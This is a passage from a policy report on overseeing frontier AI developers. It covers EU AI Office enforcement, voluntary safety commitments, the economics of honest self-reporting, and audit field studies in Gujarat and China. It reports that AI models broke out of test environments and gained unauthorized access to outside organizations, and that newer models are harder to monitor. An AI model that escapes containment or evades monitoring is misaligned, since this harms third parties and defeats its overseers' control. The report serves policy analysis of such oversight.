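If the office finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer binding commitments instead. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to believe the company broke the law. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

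Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for companies that refuse requests for information or access, or that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusals. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that made a careful but mistaken judgement should be safe from a fine.

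It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of outsiders who could evaluate a frontier model as even more limited. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has tried to bring in outside expertise. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and it has invited bids for technical help, including testing AI agents.

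In its guidance, the European Commission also calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and says these will continue now that it has formal powers. A dialogue takes less work than an investigation and may get a problem fixed sooner. But if the developer ran and described the tests being discussed, the Commission is still relying on the developer's own account.

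### The first requests for information

Published accounts give different dates for the AI Office's first formal requests. The best-supported date is 24 August 2026, given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU and has seen the process from their side. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, so the first were sent no later than that day.

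A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

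It had good reason to ask, given OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Officials said, in remarks reported by Euronext, that both companies told the Commission before they told the public and handed over documents voluntarily.

The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. In November it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about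 reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A company can be open about an incident already in the news but disclose little about how often such incidents happen. Experts on the Scientific Panel have told Virkkunen they worry that many incidents may go unreported.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. So far the Commission has announced no finding that either company broke the law.

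### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for those purposes before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this activity and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

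A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

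On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better case when a model never goes on sale. The laboratory comparison is a reason to regulate escapes, but it doesn't show that this law regulates them. The Commission's position is stronger if the developer later releases the model. Signatories of the Code have agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and it would be odd if a developer could ignore a serious escape when writing the Model Report. The answer matters a lot because a developer's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released.

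Even a broad reading of the law wouldn't give the AI Office the means to check what providers tell it. Uuk summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing use and evaluation results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

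The request to verify computing use matters because that figure largely determines whether a model falls under Article 55. Checking evaluation results would be harder because it would take staff who can run the tests themselves. The letter's case for more capacity is therefore persuasive even if the AI Office's legal powers are already broad enough.

### The Seoul commitments

The summit promises cover many of the same subjects as the EU rules but give regulators no legal powers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. They also endorsed existing good practices, such as having people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses.

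| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | When to use outside evaluators |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
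| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| V | Keep improving its ability to assess and reduce risks | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and enough resources to keep these promises | What counts as enough |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying them out, and share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
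| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows the framework | Whether outsiders take part |

Clause IV is stronger than anything in SB 53, because a company that followed it would abandon a model it couldn't make safe. But the clause depends on the threshold in clause II, which the company sets. Signatories should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but no government has to agree to the threshold. As in California, a company can change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

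No official body checks whether the signatories comply. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but didn't create an inspector, a complaints procedure or a penalty, so outside researchers have had to work out which companies kept their commitments. The promises still had some effect on later rules. California now requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that the companies promised in Seoul, and the Code of Practice builds on the same idea of setting thresholds in advance.

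Later summits added little on testing. The Paris summit in February 2025 was the deadline for the frameworks, but its main declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, was about inclusive and sustainable AI and included no new safety tests for developers. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers voluntarily committed to share anonymized, aggregate information about how people use AI and to improve evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal failures that English ones miss. The developers didn't agree to common thresholds or to outside checks on their results.

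Since then, the push for international rules has come mostly from outside the summit series. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asks the EU to support. Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress after the US midterm elections in November 2026, but said it would take time.

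## What economic theory says about truthful self-reporting

Economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a company will reveal even bad news about its product without any law requiring it to. AI developers rarely meet those conditions, so whether they report truthfully depends largely on what they could gain or lose by misreporting.

### When silence gives a company away

Suppose three companies sell AI models that differ only in safety. Customers who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 a month for the safest, $60 for the next safest and $30 for the most dangerous. Each company has tested its model and can either prove the result at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie.

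If all three companies stay silent, customers can't tell the models apart and will pay the average, $60. The company with the safest model can instead publish its result and charge $90. Customers will then pay a silent company only $45, the average value of the other two models, so the company with the second-safest model publishes too and charges $60. Customers correctly infer from the last company's silence that its model is the most dangerous, so that company gets $30 whether it publishes or not.

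Economists use the term unraveling for the process in which buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, so sellers disclose what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with boxes of apples. A seller who says only that a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer, and named a regulated firm and its regulator as another case. A regulator who followed this logic would treat every gap in a safety report as a sign of danger.

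Grossman concluded that laws requiring disclosure are unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, but urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion to other cases. Grossman also thought that under very broad disclosure laws, sellers afraid of lawsuits might publish so much that buyers couldn't find what mattered.

### How unraveling fails

The argument fails if customers can't check the claims. All three companies would say their models were safe, customers would ignore these claims, and every model would sell for $60 again. A developer's statement that its model scored 54% on a biology test is close to this case, because readers don't have the transcripts.

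Companies can also choose which true results to report. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. The buyer can make this assumption only if he knows that the other results exist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, and a reader who saw only that score could be misled.

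Unraveling also breaks down when a company might not know how dangerous its model is. Suppose there is an even chance that a company hasn't tested its model, and it has no way to prove that it hasn't. If the company stays silent, its model could be untested, and so worth $60 on average, or the dangerous kind, worth $30. The first is three times as likely, so customers will pay $52.50. A company that knows its model is dangerous therefore gains $22.50 by staying silent. AI developers often have a similarly plausible excuse. If a system card gives no result from a laboratory trial, the trial may have gone badly or nobody may have run it.

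One remedy is to make companies publish whatever they find, but *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) showed that this can discourage them from looking. In the example, a company that tests its model and may hide the result gets $90, $60 or $52.50, an average of $67.50. Without a test it gets $52.50, so testing is worth $15 per customer. If it must publish every result, it gets $90, $60 or $30, an average of $60. But an untested model now sells for $60 too, because customers know that the company isn't hiding a result, so the company gains nothing by paying for a test.

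Polinsky and Shavell (2012) warn that a disclosure duty could in this way leave companies with little to disclose. The natural response is to require the tests too, as the EU's Code of Practice does. But a company can still test badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do so, such as making little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, skipping relevant tests and giving outside testers a weaker version of the model.

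Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, unraveling is often incomplete in practice. For example, when nutrition labels are voluntary, sellers of good products tend to use them, while sellers of bad ones often don't. Making the labels compulsory still changes what people buy, which suggests shoppers hadn't fully worked out what a missing label meant.

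### When a false report pays

If outsiders can't easily verify a claim, the company's honesty depends on the consequences of getting caught. Let G be what the company gains from a false report, p the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about its average profit will report truthfully if:

p × F > G

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion has a model that fails a safety test. An honest report would delay the release and cost the developer $50 million, while a false one would avoid the delay. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, one false report would leave the developer $49 million better off even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. With a fine that large, honesty would be less expensive on average if the chance of detection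 were above 3.3% ($50 million divided by $1.5 billion).

Regulators may well impose less than the maximum fine. If the developer expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 33% to deter it from lying. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps the $50 million even if it is caught. If officials caught the lie before release and imposed the delay anyway, the developer would lose that gain (G) as well as paying the fine (F), and deterrence would require p × (F + G) > G, where p is the chance of detection. Even a $1 million fine could then deter the developer, but only if the chance of detection was above 98%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a condition of this kind for misleading reports by AI agents.

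California's fine applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. If it counted sixty false statements separately, the fine could reach $60 million, which would deter the developer if the chance of detection exceeded 83%. A developer that repeats the lie with each new model is more likely to be caught eventually, but it also gains from each lie. If officials have a 3% chance of detecting each false report, they have a 26% chance of detecting at least one in ten. Lying would still be profitable under the EU's maximum fine, because each false report would bring in $50 million and add only $45 million in expected fines. It would stop being profitable if one discovery led officials to reopen the earlier reports.

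A company caught misreporting may also lose customers. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality to protect future profits. If exposure would cost the developer $2 billion in future profits, a 2.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, even if the fine were only $1 million. But businesses that use a model to write code may not leave over a hidden biology test result. A company that expects the next six months to decide who leads the market may also care little about profits several years away.

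Lawsuits can work in a similar way. Grossman showed that buyers don't need to know a product's quality if the seller fully compensates them when it fails. Polinsky and Shavell found that companies liable for all the harm their products cause have no reason to hide the risks from customers. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would lose no more than if it had caused $200 billion.

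Since penalties have limits, regulators also need to improve their chances of detecting a false report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The auditor would catch a given fault 32% of the time in one audit and 69% of the time over three yearly audits. AI developers replace their models within months, too soon to wait for three yearly audits, so for AI it matters more that each audit is thorough.

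### Lower penalties for those who confess

Regulators can also encourage companies to report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why this saves money. Suppose a developer has broken a safety rule, the fine is $200 million and the chance of detection is 5%. Staying silent costs the developer $10 million on average. If the regulator lowers the fine to $9.9 million for companies that confess, the developer does slightly better by confessing.

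A lower penalty for companies that confess barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule faces almost the same expected cost as before. The regulator doesn't have to spend money catching the companies that confess, and those companies pay a moderate, guaranteed sum instead of running a small risk of a huge one.

But the discount can't be too generous. If confession carried no penalty, a company could break the rule, keep the gain and confess. The threat of detection also has to be real. With a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, a company would pay at most $50,000 to confess, and its legal fees might be higher than that. The approach probably works better for incidents, such as a model escaping from a test, than for flawed evaluations, because a company can only confess to something it knows about.

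### Inspecting at random

Game theorists model a regulator that can't check every report as playing an inspection game with companies. Companies would lie if the regulator never inspected, but if they never lied, inspections would waste money and the regulator would want to stop. In the usual solution, both sides act partly at random, with the regulator inspecting some of the time and companies lying some of the time.

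In the example with the $1.5 billion fine, the regulator inspects just often enough that the developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth. If an inspection always exposes a lie, that is 3.3% of the time. The developer lies just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. If an inspection costs $2 million and catching a false report is worth $40 million to the public, the developer lies 5% of the time. Raising the fine wouldn't reduce the lying. The regulator would inspect less often, and the developer would still lie 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on the cost of an inspection and the value of catching a false report.

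The regulator can do better by announcing a plan and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. It might promise to inspect four of every 100 reports, chosen at random regardless of their contents. Lying would then gain the developer $50 million but cost it $60 million on average, so it would tell the truth. If an inspection exposed a lie only 32% of the time, the regulator would have to inspect 11 of every 100 reports. A legislature could write the random inspections into law so that officials couldn't quietly drop them when money ran short.

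*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a general model of costly audits in which the chance of an audit can depend on what someone reports. An AI regulator could similarly audit more often when a report allows a company to avoid extra safeguards, such as when a score falls just below the threshold for requiring them.

### Recent models of AI disclosure and audits

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) asks why a developer would publish evidence of danger if doing so might spur on a competitor. Its main example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders but also revealed to rivals what the model could do.

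In Ding's model, a developer privately learns whether its AI is dangerous and how advanced its research is. It can publish proof of the danger or stay silent, but it can't fake the proof. A warning prompts defenders to take precautions and may prompt a rival to speed up. Ding assumes that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and that advanced developers lose more when a rival speeds up. As a result, whenever warnings make the rival speed up, advanced developers withhold dangerous findings more often than others do. Regulators who rely on voluntary warnings may therefore hear least from the developers most likely to have dangerous findings.

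Ding works through an example with invented numbers. Among developers with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others report it, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises those reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, which makes the risk of an accident higher than if nobody could issue warnings. With the smaller reward and a confidential channel to defenders, about 31% of advanced developers and 33% of the others report, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as with the smaller reward alone.

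This is a good argument for letting developers report some findings in confidence, as the EU does with Model Reports. But Ding's model rules out false reports, so it can't show whether confidentiality would make lying easier by keeping outside researchers from checking developers' claims. Ding does suggest finding out what developers held back by comparing their public warnings with confidential evaluation records they would have to give an overseer.

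Developers sometimes volunteer bad news, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers one possible explanation. In its general model, only the company knows what it would gain or lose by disclosing, and outsiders' uncertainty about this can lead companies to reveal unfavourable results.

Models of AI audits tend to assume the quantities that a regulator would want to know. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets the chance that an auditor reports a fault it has caught at 60%, 90% or 100%, depending on the auditor's independence, and at zero for a company reviewing itself. Because the zero is an assumption, the model can't be used to estimate how useful self-review is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates evaluators whose revenue depends on the companies they test, but it removes the usual delay in reporting results to show the problem at its most extreme.

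*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies an inspection game to the narrower problem of removing people's data from a trained model. A company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. The company weighs the damage to its model's performance against a possible fine and the cost of correcting the work later. Data removal is easier to model than a safety evaluation because thoroughness has a numerical scale.

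### The missing numbers

The $50 million gain in the worked example is invented, and outsiders rarely know the real figure. Delaying a minor update might cost a developer almost nothing, but a delay that let a rival take the lead could cost billions. If the gain were $2 billion, the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion wouldn't be enough to deter misreporting, even if detection were certain.

The deterrence condition doesn't cover honest mistakes, because a developer that makes one isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. Fines for mistakes might make developers test more carefully or test less, and theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect would be larger.

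Detection rates are hard to estimate because the lies that regulators miss don't appear in their records. A regulator that has caught three false reports can't tell whether companies filed three or 100. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of reports against independent measurements, much as researchers did with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

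## Field studies of self-reported pollution and paid auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had the measurements repeated and found that about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. They then worked with the state regulator to change the rules for hiring and paying auditors, and these false readings fell by about 80%. Illinois's audit law and several proposals elsewhere would have AI developers hire their own auditors too.

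### The old system in Gujarat

The state's high court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Every year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm. The firm visited three times, sampled the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

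Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors known for leniency got more work. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use in enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

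### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants were under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half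 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know anyone would check their work.

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% were above it. In the repeat measurements, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit. The auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

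Across all pollutants, the new rules cut the rate of false compliance readings from about 29% to about 5%. But auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. At least part of the improvement therefore came from firms changing how they reported, rather than from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

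### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

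The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, and they also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them. Audits of AI developers may change little if the largest possible fine is $1 million.

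About 30% of plants still filed no audit in a given year under the new rules, much the same as under the old ones. The researchers suspected that especially dirty plants had been avoiding audits under the old system. Even so, they tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still invent the readings, and repeat visits give auditors less incentive to report accurately if plants can still reward leniency by rehiring them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence on their effect. But that comparison wasn't randomized, so something else that changed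 at the same time could explain the rise. A legislature that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80% improvement.

### What happens when the measuring changes

Local officials in China also had a reason to report clean air, because their promotions depended partly on meeting targets. Until about 2013, they collected the pollution data themselves and sent it to the central government, which didn't validate it. The government then connected the monitors to a system that transmits readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities.

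Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average level after the switch. The PM10 instruments had not changed, and satellite data showed no sudden worsening of the air. Of the 74 cities the researchers could study individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

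The distortion was much smaller for other pollutants. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide readings didn't change significantly. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from falsifying the other readings. This supports concentrating AI audits on the results that decide whether a developer must delay a release or add safeguards.

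A report can mislead even if every reading in it is accurate. In the United States, many air monitors run only once every six days, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency used to publish in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied the air around 1,193 of these sites using satellite data from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and the gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared after a monitor shut down, and sites with daily monitoring showed no gap.

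Local governments seem to have played a part. They often issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy when the air is bad, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on monitored days.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 2014 to 2020 and found about 9% more fine-particle pollution on unmonitored days near sites that ran every third day. Its result for sites that ran every sixth day was inconclusive. This is nearly the reverse of what Zou found, since Zou's gap at three-day sites was tiny and not statistically significant. The two studies cover different years and measure pollution differently, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure for a particular schedule.

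The inspectors also found a 4% gap at daily monitors on days when the monitors were off, which a published calendar can't explain. They suggested that local agencies might switch monitors off when they expect bad air, but found no evidence of malice at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to screen monitors regularly against other pollution data.

An AI regulator that announced its tests months ahead would create a similar opportunity. A developer could train its model on the type of question it expected, or tighten its safeguards for the week of the test. Testing at random times would help, as would access to the version of the model that customers use.

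### Companies that confess and employees who talk

For years, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that monitor themselves and disclose the violations they find, which is the kind of policy economists recommend. Regulators may be tempted to inspect these companies less, so it matters whether the companies behave better after disclosing.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. On average, those that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records. Those with a history of violations showed no significant gains, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them.

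In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the leniency they received seemed justified. However, companies chose whether to take part, and well-run companies may be more likely both to confess and to improve. Companies have also tended to use the policy more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. When an AI developer with a good record reports that a model escaped from a test, regulators probably have reason to trust it more, but the same report is much weaker evidence when the developer has broken its safety framework before.

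Many companies never report their own misconduct, so others have to uncover it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, and industry regulators another 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial reporting, only 7%.

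Money also seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Employees brought 41% of the cases to light in healthcare, where those who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The study covered only frauds that were discovered, so the figures don't show how many each group missed, but they do suggest that auditors are a poor substitute for whistleblowers. California's law on frontier models protects some employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them for coming forward.

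### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

The leading American proposal relies on licensed independent verification organizations. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety outcomes, licensed organizations would compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers would take part to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, and the organizations would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verification organizations.

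The best argument for this approach is that it makes up for governments' shortage of experts and slow lawmaking. Private specialists could update their tests as models change, and competition would give them a reason to improve. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that other industries already work this way, since drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough and public companies don't certify their own accounts.

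AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. The Gujarat results make this a serious objection. The auditors there also sent their reports to a regulator that could withdraw their licences, but hard competition for business drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

Supporters could fairly reply that Gujarat's regulator rarely looked at the audits, and that a better-funded federal regulator would. A few well-known AI auditors might also protect their reputations more carefully than Gujarat's dozens of little-known firms did. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but point out that it hasn't been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States. They had in mind the credit rating agencies, whose customers included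 the companies issuing the securities they rated.

The state could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. This option has the best experimental support, because the Gujarat package included both assignment and central payment. A developer couldn't drop an auditor who gave it bad news, and auditors wouldn't have to compete on price. The arrangement would be unusual, though. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

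Assigning auditors at random would also be harder for AI than for textile plants. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, all doing a fairly standard job. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and a random draw might send a cybersecurity firm to judge a biology risk. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, which is one reason embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business takes a lot of work. A regulator could also draw at random from a shortlist of qualified auditors without conflicts of interest.

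Officials could also choose auditors for political reasons. A government might pick a lenient auditor to help a favoured developer release a model quickly, or a strict one for a developer it disliked. Drawing auditors at random from a list would limit this, but someone would still have to decide which auditors to include.

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the damage out of its own capital, whereas an auditor who misses a danger may lose some reputation. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless developers more. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an institute to promote AI audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that insurers, investors or business customers might push developers into hiring auditors even without a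 law.

Insurance probably works best for harms that are common enough for insurers to learn from their claims, such as leaked customer data or faulty code. It is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose an accident that would cause $1 trillion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it would have little reason to pay for a $20 million inspection. The insurer would also have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability. Developers could also choose insurers that asked fewer questions, although those insurers would at least be risking their own money.

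The field evidence most strongly supports taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, as long as someone also checks the auditors' work. If Congress lets developers hire their own verifiers, it could still add the repeat checks used in Gujarat. A government team could redo a random fifth of each verifier's tests without warning and revoke the licences of verifiers whose results were consistently too favourable. This would need far fewer government experts than testing every model from scratch. But the Gujarat experiment didn't test repeat checks on their own, and they might achieve much less if developers still hired the verifiers.

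### Measuring what an AI model can do

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on what to measure. Two teams can sample the same chimney ten days apart and compare their readings with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If one team finds 140 and the other 400, someone probably made a mistake or lied.

Parts of an AI audit are like this. For example, a second team can compare a reported score with the records or confirm that security controls are in place. AI is in one respect easier to check than a plant's emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can preserve the exact model it tested and let someone else repeat the test.

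It is much harder to check a claim that a model gives amateurs no significant help in making a virus. There is no agreed unit for that danger, so one team might find little risk using multiple-choice questions while another finds a lot by watching novices in a laboratory, even if both work honestly and carefully. There is also no equivalent of the satellite data that exposed the false readings in China. Regulators can't wait to see whether harm occurs, because the worst harms are rare and the audit is meant to prevent them.

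Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire. In Gujarat, the bonus rewarded auditors whose readings matched the second measurement. If the second measurement of an AI risk is mostly another expert's judgement, auditors would earn more by predicting what that expert will say. An auditor who spotted a danger that the expert had missed would lose money for reporting it.

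## Emissions testing: how carmakers' results misled regulators

Volkswagen misled American regulators for years with diesel cars that passed the official test but emitted many times the legal limit on the road. The regulators checked some of the company's results, but they used the same laboratory test, which the cars' software could detect. Carmakers in Europe found ways to get flattering fuel-use results without breaking the rules.

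### How carmakers got approval

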